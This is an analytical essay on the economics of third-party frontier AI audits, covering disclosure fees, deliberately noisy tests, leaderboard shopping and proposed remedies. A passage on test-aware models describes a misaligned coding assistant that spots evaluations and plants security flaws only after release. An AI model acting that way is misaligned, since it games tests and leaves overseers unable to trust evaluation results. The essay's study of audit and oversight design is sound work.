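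METR plans to carry out two assessments at OpenAI. One will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and METR will set its own priorities within that run. The other will test OpenAI's monitoring of its models.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyse models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report that Goodfire had turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for over $5 billion. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI pays for the assessment.

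Under the theory, Goodfire has little reason to be vague. Ali and colleagues assume that a test helps nobody use the asset better, but OpenAI's researchers want these results so they can fix their models. Suppose an accurate diagnosis saves OpenAI $10 million in failed training and a vague one saves $2 million. OpenAI would pay up to five times as much for the accurate one. The danger for outsiders is that they will not see the diagnosis, because a client that buys advice for its own use has no obligation to share the unflattering parts.

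### Accenture

Accenture comes closest to the commercial evaluator in the theory, and outsiders know least about its contract terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or governments. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm that depends on a supplier's product may hesitate to damage the supplier's reputation, especially if it recommends that product to its own clients.

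Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that many details of the arrangement were still undecided. No one has confirmed whether any part of Accenture's fee depends on publication, whether Accenture needs permission to publish, or whether it is allowed to reveal that Anthropic has withheld something.

| Engagement | Does the developer pay? | What the developer can keep out of the public report | Can the evaluator reveal that something is missing? |
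|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether a finding depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Confidential information on request, and unconfirmed statements by employees | Yes, with an explanation of the effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No, apart from computing and workspace | Non-public information on request, and all results on internal-only models | Yes |
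| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Yes, on unconfirmed terms | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The three evaluators with the best-documented right to reveal gaps are nonprofits or began under one, and two of them take no fee. This leaves the prediction about disclosure fees untested, because the terms of the arrangements that might include such fees are still private.

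### What happens when the evaluator can mention the gap?

In Ali and colleagues' model, the evaluator can charge because buyers can't tell an owner who skipped the test from one who hid the result. If the evaluator has the right to reveal that something is missing, buyers can tell the two apart. The consequences depend on what the evaluator may reveal.

Suppose the asset is again equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, with an accurate test, no testing fee and a disclosure fee of 0.3, but the evaluator now announces every test it runs. An owner who tests and discloses nothing sells for 0, while an owner who hasn't tested sells for 0.5, because buyers no longer suspect a hidden result. Testing brings an average price of 0.5 but costs 0.15 in fees on average, so the owner does better to refuse. The same is true of any test, accurate or noisy, that the owner would end up paying for.

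An evaluator that depends on fees from voluntary tests thus has a reason not to ask for the right to announce those tests, because it would lose its market if it did. METR and Transluce lose nothing by insisting on that right. If a commercial evaluator insisted on it, its clients would need another reason to pay, such as the audit's help in making a safer model.

A developer that has promised an audit under the White House commitments can't easily refuse one. Suppose everyone knows the test will take place, but the developer decides whether to publish the score and owes the fee only if it publishes. The test with scores of 0, 3/4 and 1 still guarantees the evaluator about 0.278, compared with 0.25 for the accurate test. The owner in that example always took the free test, so announcing the test doesn't change this result. Once audits are routine, the right to announce that one has taken place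 no longer protects readers against noise.

A right to publish the conclusion does protect them, because the evaluator then has no disclosure left to sell. METR has this right at Anthropic. Anthropic can redact the evidence for METR's conclusion, but that can't make the conclusion more favorable, because METR has already taken the redacted evidence into account.

Redaction takes away readers' ability to judge METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, made this argument in a personal essay before the assessment came out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that publishing evidence lets outside scientists see which evaluators are competent, and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Both an honest evaluator and a captured one can write that their conclusions rest on redacted material, so the right to disclose this is worth most to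 an evaluator that has already earned some trust by publishing its evidence elsewhere.

Cotra and Apollo also differ on what an evaluator should produce. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Cotra thinks that most of these claims are too vague to verify, and that the field first needs far more evidence about risk. A verdict on a claim can easily become a pass-or-fail grade, and economic theory suggests that such grades will suit a seller who wants to reveal no more than necessary. But a developer that commits to a precise claim also gives critics something definite to disprove. Apollo's promise to list the questions it couldn't assess helps too, because readers can then tell an unanswered question from a pass.

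### The Arena leaderboard

The closest commercial case of hidden results comes from Arena, a chatbot ranking formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's rating, much as game results determine a chess player's. The rating measures what visitors like rather than safety, but a high place is valuable publicity.

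*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena had let a handful of developers test many variants of a model privately and choose which result to publish. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. Readers of the leaderboard saw only the chosen result and could not tell how many other variants had been tested.

Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating would be about 20 points above their true value on average, assuming chance typically moves each rating by 10 points. This is the ratings shopping described earlier, except that the developer consults one evaluator many times instead of several evaluators once each.

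Arena replied that its policy had openly allowed testing before release since March 2024, and it disputed the paper's simulations and several of its figures. A developer that tries more variants may find one that really is better, and choosing that one isn't cheating. The policy also called for Arena to label a pre-tested model's score preliminary until enough new votes arrived after release. In the example, the average error falls from 20 points to 2 if Arena pools nine new votes with every old one, and to zero if it uses only the new votes.

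But new votes can't correct for what a developer learns about visitors' taste by watching them compare 27 variants. A model tuned to that taste will keep winning votes without being more useful elsewhere. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

At the time, developers paid nothing for a place on the leaderboard, so no disclosure fee explains these practices. Arena has since become a venture-backed company, and in September 2025 it began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses. This creates an incentive that the single-test model leaves out. If a test is accurate, a client has no reason to test the same variant twice. If its typical error is 10 points, the better of two scores is on average about 6 points too high, and the best of five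 about 12. A firm that charged for each private test could therefore sell more tests by making them noisy, and profit from the noise through testing fees alone, provided that clients could publish their best score and readers did not correct for it. Nothing suggests that Arena has added noise for this purpose, and insisting on fresh votes works against it.

### Do developers respond to bad findings?

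If buyers read silence as bad news, developers should have a reason to announce that they have fixed a known problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, looked for such announcements. It drew on 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

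Of those findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate change to the model, new safeguard or restriction on access that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found none in 154 cases, or 86 percent. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings, but only one led to binding action.

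The 86 percent figure may include problems that developers fixed, because a company that quietly fixes a flaw, or announces a general improvement without crediting anyone, counts as having made no response. Some companies have good reason to keep a fix quiet, since describing it may help attackers get around it. Documented responses can also be unreliable. After METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, OpenAI announced that it had closed the ones affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

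The study starts from published reports, so it can't count the ones that developers withheld. It also doesn't separate paid evaluations from unpaid ones, and academics who test a public model don't need the developer's permission to publish. The 211 unfavourable findings therefore show that unfavourable results are often published, but not that this happens under developer-pays contracts.

The results suggest that developers feel little pressure to respond publicly. Apparently, few customers refuse a model because its developer hasn't explained what it did about a hazard. Specialists are more demanding: critics noticed within days that OpenAI's assessors lacked access to Slack, and Anthropic's redactions received nearly as much attention as METR's estimate. But the evaluators had pointed out those gaps themselves. It is unknown whether ordinary buyers draw any conclusion when a report isn't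 published. If they don't, an evaluator paid on publication would earn more from an accurate test than from a noisy one.

### Telling honest imprecision from deliberate noise

AI evaluations are often imprecise for reasons unrelated to fees, and the simplest is a small sample. If a model passes all 300 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials. Even that rate could mean many failures for a product with millions of users.

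Weak elicitation is another cause. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator has to find the prompts, tools and methods that bring out its best performance. A team with a week may honestly report that it couldn't get a model to write a working cyberattack, and so underestimate the danger, when a better-equipped team with a month might have succeeded.

Evaluators also often get access late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, they usually received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not see how the model had behaved during internal use at the company, where some of the most serious risks may arise, or check whether the company's monitoring covered every place the model was running.

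More trials won't help if the model can tell a test from real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coding assistant that has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant plants security flaws at random in 1 percent of its coding tasks, it will almost certainly be caught in 1,000 tests, and a clean record lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned to less than one in 20,000. But if it recognises every test and plants them only after release, a clean record leaves that chance at 50 percent.

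In an intermediate case with the same numbers, the misaligned assistant recognises 90 percent of the tests and plants flaws in 1 percent of the rest. It then has about a 37 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Since all aligned assistants pass too, an assistant with a clean record still has a 27 percent chance of being misaligned.

The most profitable audit also produces this one-sided pattern when a regulator has a fixed release threshold. A record of false passes without false alarms is therefore weaker evidence against an AI evaluator than against someone who tests cars, because a model that recognises tests can cause this pattern without the evaluator's help.

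| Cause of imprecision | Likely pattern of errors | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Few samples | Scores too high and too low | More trials |
| Weak elicitation | Dangerous abilities underestimated | More time, better tools, a second team |
| Short or narrow access | Questions left open | Earlier and wider access |
| Model recognises tests | Unsafe models pass, safe ones rarely fail | More realistic tests, study of the model's internal workings |
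| Deliberate noise | Depends on the contract and the audience | A different fee or a required level of precision |

To identify deliberate noise, an investigator would first want to know what more the evaluator could have done for little money. Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 and tests a model's refusals with 20 prompts, and each extra prompt costs $2. If the model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, chance typically moves the result by about 7 percentage points. Another 380 prompts would cost $760 and cut that to 1.5 points, so an evaluator that didn't run them would need to explain why.

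The firm might just be careless, so the investigator would also compare its work under different contracts. If it used 20 prompts for every client, carelessness or habit would be the likelier explanation. If it used 400 for clients who paid a flat fee and 20 for those who paid on publication, the investigator would first suspect the fee. Firms in Gujarat that worked under two systems at once provided this kind of evidence about leniency.

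An investigator could find out where detail was lost by comparing an evaluator's test logs with its private report, and the private report with the published one. Precise logs and a vague private report would suggest that the evaluator removed the detail, while a vague published report based on a precise private one, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, would suggest that the developer did. A second team could repeat the tests to see whether greater precision was possible.

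Counting bad outcomes would take too long. If an accurate test passes 5 percent of unsafe models and a deliberately noisy one passes 26 percent, an investigator would need to know whether roughly 45 unsafe models passed under each kind of contract to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Frontier developers don't release that many models, so the comparison has to use individual test questions. A single audit may contain thousands of them.

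METR now works at two frontier developers but charges neither, so comparing its reports can't show the effect of a fee. Comparing reports from a firm such as Accenture or Schellman would be informative if one client paid it a flat fee and another paid on publication, but outsiders can't identify such a firm while fee terms stay private.

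## Which rules on payment and publication would remove the incentive?

The simplest remedy is a flat fee that the developer owes whether or not it publishes the report. This removes the profit from noisy audits in Ali and colleagues' model, but it gives the evaluator no reason to prefer accurate ones. If more precise audits cost more to run, the evaluator will do as little as the contract allows.

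Such a rule would reduce evaluators' income. When an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the revenue guarantee falls from about 0.316 to 0.25, so an evaluator whose audits cost 0.28 to run would leave the market. Buyers of the asset would be no worse off without the audit, but a safety audit might have found a flaw that the developer could fix.

The rule also does little when a model's release depends on an audit, because developers will then pay in advance for a test that is easier to pass. And if developers already know how good their models are, a flat fee can itself reward vague audits, as in Lizzeri's example of the blank certificate.

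### Does the evaluators' own standard cover a fee due on publication?

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has come close to proposing a ban on payment that depends on findings. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and sets five conditions for credible work inside a developer. The first is that evaluators should not accept any payment or reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings".

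It is unclear whether this covers a disclosure fee. A contract might pay the evaluator $1 million if the developer publishes the report, whatever it contains. Under the contract's literal terms, the payment depends on the developer's decision and not on the findings. But a developer that publishes good reports and withholds bad ones will pay only when the findings are good, so in practice the evaluator's income depends on the findings.

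The letter's third condition helps close this gap. It requires public release of findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redaction to protect interests such as security and privacy. If the developer can't stop publication, it will owe the $1 million every time, so the disclosure fee is in effect a fee for testing. But a developer that accepted the first condition without the third could still sign the contract. Adding "or on whether the findings are published" to the first condition would prevent this.

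The first condition also rules out evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture, the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, would probably fail that test.

### A register of audits

A public register would reduce the ambiguity that lets an evaluator charge for disclosure. Before testing, the evaluator would enter its name, the model version and the scope of the work. Later it would record whether it had finished and whether a report had come out. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason. Readers who see only the published trials can't tell how many others there were.

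The register would also make ratings shopping much harder. The noisy test gives a score of 80 to four in five sound models and one in five flawed ones. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators to run it and publishes only one score, an 80. Without a register, a buyer who suspects shopping values the model at 67. If the register lists two other audits with no published result, the buyer infers that both scored 20 and values the model at 20.

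However, a register alone would leave auditors with no customers, because a developer that could prove it had commissioned no test would have no reason to buy one. The rules therefore also need to require testing.

Developers would object that entries reveal unreleased models to their rivals. The register could keep entries sealed until the model is released, with a time stamp to show when the evaluator made them. Exploratory work is a harder problem, because a developer that wants outsiders to attack an early version and suggest fixes may hesitate if every attempt goes on the public record. An exemption would help, but developers might then relabel any audit that went badly as exploratory, so the evaluator would have to record each audit's purpose before starting it.

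### A duty to publish

An evaluator can profit from selling noisy audits as long as the developer decides whether to publish the score, even when everyone knows that a test has taken place. Requiring publication removes this remaining incentive. Testing must also be required, because Matthews and Postlewaite found that a seller who must disclose any result will prefer not to test.

With both duties in force, the developer in the asset market sells at the average value whichever test it takes. It has no financial reason to care about accuracy, so it will choose the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. If a thorough audit costs $2 million and a superficial one $200,000, the superficial one saves it $1.8 million. The two duties remove the profit from deliberate noise, but audits may still be noisy because developers choose cheaper ones.

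Publication can also do harm. Canada's AI Safety Institute, in an essay that UK AISI summarises, argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and how it worked, while withholding details such as test questions about weapons and methods for defeating safeguards. Those details would help attackers, and developers could train later models on the questions.

The FRONTIER Act has some useful disclosure rules. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If federal or participating state officials think a redaction goes too far, they can ask the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review it, and the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide. For the bill's most demanding assessments, the evaluator must also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't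 bargain over the wording before the government receives the report, unless the evaluator informally shares a draft.

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) objects that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill does require developers and evaluators to keep assessment reports and the material behind them for at least five years. An investigator could then compare a vague report with the evidence the evaluator had at the time, but the requirement would not help if nobody had recorded a decision when they made it.

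### Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer

A developer that must publish an audit still wants a friendly auditor. In Gujarat, random assignment of auditors and payment from a central pool were two of the four changes that together made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less common. Both changes would be possible for AI audits, though the market is much smaller.

Suppose three evaluators examine similar models and pass 50, 55 and 70 percent of them. A developer free to choose will hire the third. If a lottery assigns the evaluator instead, the average pass rate falls from 70 to about 58 percent. If the developer may reject one name, it will reject the strictest, and the average rises to 62.5 percent. The veto also gives every evaluator a reason to avoid being known as the strictest. A developer should therefore have to give a specific reason for rejecting an evaluator,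 such as its ties to a competitor.

Random assignment would match evaluators to tasks less well. A lottery among all licensed firms could send biology specialists to inspect a system for monitoring agents, so the assigning body would have to draw lots within each field. Some fields may have only two or three competent teams. New evaluators also need time to learn a developer's internal systems, and frequent rotation would waste that time.

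Someone also has to run the lottery. An obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If evaluators got their assignments from such a body, political preferences could influence them as a client's preferences do now.

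If evaluators are paid from a common fund, their income no longer depends on the goodwill of the developer they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund, with contributions from frontier companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these developers, would start it. The Forum's 2025 technical report on third-party assessments describes how member firms arrange them "where appropriate". A fund that these firms controlled would protect an evaluator that displeased one developer, but not from a shared preference for lenient audits.

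A levy that a regulator collected and spent would be safer, and it need not be large. Suppose each of the six developers that signed the White House accord needed 20 full-time evaluators, each costing $500,000 a year including overheads. The total would be $60 million a year, or $10 million per developer. That is about 0.3 percent of the yearly AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules begin. A levy would not be wholly new, since the bill would already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

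Central payment doesn't by itself make evaluators work hard, because an evaluator with a guaranteed flat fee can save money by running fewer tests. In Gujarat, independent teams repeated some of the measurements to catch such shortcuts.

### Requiring a minimum level of accuracy

A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that the organisations that build AI models also decide what counts as passing. A regulator could decide this instead and set a minimum accuracy for the tests, which would stop evaluators from choosing a noisy one.

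Brundage and colleagues offer a starting point with four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. According to the blog of RockCyber, a security company, they treat AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The two highest levels are not yet achievable, for technical and organisational reasons.

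The levels mostly describe how deeply an auditor can look and how much it must take on trust. Deeper access would reduce unintentional imprecision, much of which comes from late or narrow access. But an evaluator with excellent access could still run 20 prompts when its budget allowed 400, or write "adequate" when it had measured a failure rate. A rule against deliberate noise would also have to specify how often the audit must catch a real problem.

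Too few models are released for outsiders to work out how often an evaluator passes flawed ones. A regulator could instead plant known flaws in copies of a model and give them to the evaluator to test. If the evaluator finds all of 29 planted flaws, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of flaws of that kind. An evaluator that passed 26 percent of flawed models, as the most profitable noisy test does at even odds, would almost never find all 29.

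This check would be expensive, and building realistic copies would require the developer's help. The evaluator must not be able to recognise the copies, or it will work harder on them than on ordinary audits. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws nobody has thought of.

Rules on accuracy can also require auditors to measure the wrong thing. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A regulator would learn nothing about cyberattacks from even a very precise measurement of how often a model refuses rude requests.

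Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to promote private verification, warns against fixed rules for a technology that changes faster than laws do. It prefers competing verifiers that can improve their own methods. This is a good objection to a law that lists particular benchmarks, but a weaker one to a required detection rate, which leaves the choice of method to the evaluator.

### Rewarding evaluators for finding danger

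Regulators could also pay for results, as the Gujarat researchers did when they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. For AI, this could mean paying evaluators a bounty for each dangerous model or practice they uncover. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows how a bounty can fail. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread as people copy whatever has been profitable.

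Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a casual one, and the government pays evaluators $5 million for each case of unsafe behaviour they find. If developers cut corners 40 percent of the time, a thorough evaluator collects $2 million on average. But developers that expect thorough audits will behave better. If they cut corners only 5 percent of the time, the average bounty falls to $250,000, less than the extra cost of a thorough audit. Evaluators then return to casual audits, so developers start cutting corners again.

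Bova and colleagues recommend that governments reward auditors unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A careful evaluator then earns its fee even when there is nothing to find. The rule also discourages the noisy audits that are profitable under a release threshold, because the evaluator may lose its reward each time an unsafe model passes.

Penalizing evaluators only for passing unsafe models risks overregulation. Suppose an evaluator loses $1 million if it passes a model that proves unsafe, and nothing if it fails a safe one. Even when it is 99 percent sure that a model is safe, passing it costs $10,000 on average and failing it costs nothing, so the evaluator fails almost everything. In the earlier example, releasing an unsafe model did 19 times as much harm as releasing a safe one did good. To match that ratio, the penalty for failing a safe model would have to be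 about $53,000, one-nineteenth of the penalty for passing an unsafe one.

A penalty for false alarms is hard to enforce, because if a model is never released, its use can't show that it was safe. A regulator that planted flaws in some copies of a model could include sound copies too and count the false alarms. The regulator would also choose how many flaws to plant, so auditors could still earn bounties for finding them as developers improved.

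### Licensed verifiers in American bills and the EU code

Under several American proposals, governments would set the goals and license independent verification organisations, and developers would choose among them as they competed for business. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and argues that it is fundamentally flawed because the developer typically selects and pays the organisation that certifies it.

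The FRONTIER Act is the main federal example. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on 23 July 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The bill has two tiers of audit. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a third party every year to check that they follow their own safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. Developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain a licensed verifier, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months.

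The FRONTIER Act's clause on payment applies to the annual compliance audit. For licensed verifiers, the Act leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations, which must also require verifiers to report their sources of revenue. The rule on fees is therefore less definite for the verifiers' assessment, which is the more important of the two. A disclosure fee would still earn little, because developers must publish both kinds of report. A bonus for a favourable verdict would be more worrying, and the regulations would need to forbid it explicitly.

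Some of the bill's other provisions resemble the remedies already described. A verifier must submit its methods and metrics for approval, so it can't simply announce a vague test. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. However, the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do it. Reports must also describe any limits on access.

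A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This penalty for missed dangers is close to what Bova and colleagues recommend, but it also encourages a verifier to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness. The developer can switch to a rival that lists fewer, which pushes the other way, but nothing ensures that the two pressures will balance.

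The threat of losing a licence matters more because the bill removes most other threats. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only if they had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might enter the market without this protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it also means that a merely careless verifier risks only its future income.

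The bill's supporters include Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs. Purser praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but hoped for further changes, according to Capitol Releases.

California's SB 813 would have offered a larger reward to developers that met the standards of an accredited private organisation. They would have received protection from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they harm). The bill failed in this year's session, but LawAI expects similar proposals to return. Connecticut has enacted a weaker version, a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

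A legal shield makes the incentive problem worse. Like permission to release a model, the shield is all or nothing, so a developer will pay for whichever test it is most likely to pass, even if disclosure fees are banned. The shield could be worth billions of dollars to a company facing a large lawsuit, far more than any audit fee. Connecticut's partial protection makes passing less valuable, but verifiers there would still compete for clients that want to pass.

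The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and relies less on certificates. Signatories must run their own tests on models that pose systemic risks and also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none. Developers still choose the evaluator, and the second exception could tempt them not to search very hard.

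A European think tank called interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and governments to help pay for them, which would make it harder for a developer to claim that none exist. Regulators can also test models themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, draft rules would give evaluators working under the AI Act access to a model's internal parameters and to anything the developer's own employees can see. An evaluator with a legal right of access doesn't have to stay on good terms with the developer to keep working.

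### Would insurers demand better audits?

LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance as the alternative. An insurer would assess the developer's risks and then pay the claims if its assessment was too generous. It would both commission and read the audit, and would have no disclosure to sell.

Suppose half of all models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and the other half have none. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $5 million a year to break even. A rival with an accurate audit could offer the safe models cover for $1 million and leave the first insurer with the risky ones, which cost an average of $10 million a year each. An insurer that relied on a noisy audit would then lose money.

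In another essay, LawAI writes that insurers in other fields try to reduce risks because lower premiums attract customers and fewer accidents mean fewer claims to pay. Car insurers, for example, run safety courses and monitor how their customers drive.

Insurers probably couldn't do the same for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security. Some insurers are pulling back. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. These examples mostly concern companies that use AI, but the developers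 of frontier models are probably no easier to insure. Insurance creates demand for good audits, but the science they depend on has to come from elsewhere.

Insurers have too little incentive to prevent losses larger than their capital. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion in capital and covers a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer can't lose more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. It would pay no more than that to remove the risk. Insurers with little capital could also charge less than careful ones, so a mandatory scheme would need strict capital requirements.

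Trout (2024) proposes that the government replace private insurers. Developers above a certain scale would have to join a programme that charged them according to risk and covered disasters. But Trout concedes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, so their own potential losses give them no financial reason to price it properly.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. This removes doubt about whether the insurer can pay, though only up to the size of the bond. It also gives investors a reason to want accurate audits. Someone would have to define the disaster precisely enough to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

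The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discuss making developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. Developers might then insure each other, as many of the largest American law firms do, and would have a reason to check their rivals' safety. They understand the technology better than any insurer does, but antitrust authorities might object to developers looking inside competitors' laboratories.

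None of these schemes guarantees that the public will see an audit. An insurer could keep the report to itself, and customers would learn something only if regulators made the insurer publish the premium.

### Donations, public money and the Forum's critics

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't charge for audits or disclosure, which completely removes the incentive in Ali and colleagues' model. But Tech Policy Press's proposal for a common fund describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small to meet the growing demand.

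Donors may also have their own interests. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had similar ties to the groups that monitored them.

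Suppose a donor owns $10 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. A critical report that lowered the share price by 1 percent would cost the donor $100 million, ten times the annual gift. The evaluator can notice this even if the donor says nothing.

A second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), looks for loopholes in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not jobs they have just left, past consulting or pending offers. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also prohibits financial control by the developer under assessment but not by its competitors, and it does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in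 AI companies.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which an evaluator who had discussed a job with the company could still answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. This shows that the checklist is badly drafted. But METR disclosed those discussions in the same report, which the checklist did not require, and AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts that is broader than the checklist.

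Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. The first essay's answer is that public trust depends on the structure, whatever the individuals intend. This is a fair point about legitimacy but weaker as a prediction about results, since METR has openly criticised Anthropic's risk reports.

Because the field is small, a four-year ban on anyone who has worked for a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who know how such companies operate. Disclosing recent jobs, pending offers and donors' shareholdings would sacrifice much less expertise, and evaluators could keep people with serious conflicts away from the final judgment.

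All these ties would push an evaluator to be lenient or to avoid awkward questions, but none of them rewards deliberate noise. Better disclosure also couldn't remove evaluators' dependence on developers for access, which Bak-Coleman notes AEF-1 can't address. In its letter, the Forum asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, but a developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back.

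A government can give its evaluators a legal right of access, which donors can't. These evaluators also avoid fees, but their independence depends on the government of the day, as the pressure on CAISSI suggests. Funding evaluators through a mix of public money, donations and levies would at least prevent any single payer from silencing all of them.

| Remedy | Step it breaks | Remaining weakness |
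|---|---|---|
| Ban on disclosure fees | The evaluator profits by selling disclosure | No reward for accuracy, and little effect when an audit decides release |
| Public register of audits | Buyers can't tell a hidden result from a skipped test | Developers stop buying voluntary tests |
| Duty to test and publish | The developer decides which scores buyers see | The developer picks the cheapest or easiest audit |
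| Assignment by a third party | The developer chooses its evaluator | Few qualified teams, and possible political influence |
| Central payment | The evaluator's income depends on its client | No reason to work hard unless someone checks |
| Minimum accuracy | The evaluator is free to choose a noisy test | Hard to measure, and may cover the wrong risks |
| Penalties for missed dangers | An undeserved pass costs the evaluator nothing | Safe models may fail |
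| Licensed verifiers chosen by developers | The evaluator sets its own standards | Verifiers compete to be lenient |
| Mandatory insurance | Whoever commissions the audit gains from a vague one | Insurers can't cover the largest losses |
| Donations | The evaluator needs fees | Limited money, donors' interests and dependence on access |
| Government evaluators with legal access | The evaluator needs fees and the developer's permission | Political pressure |
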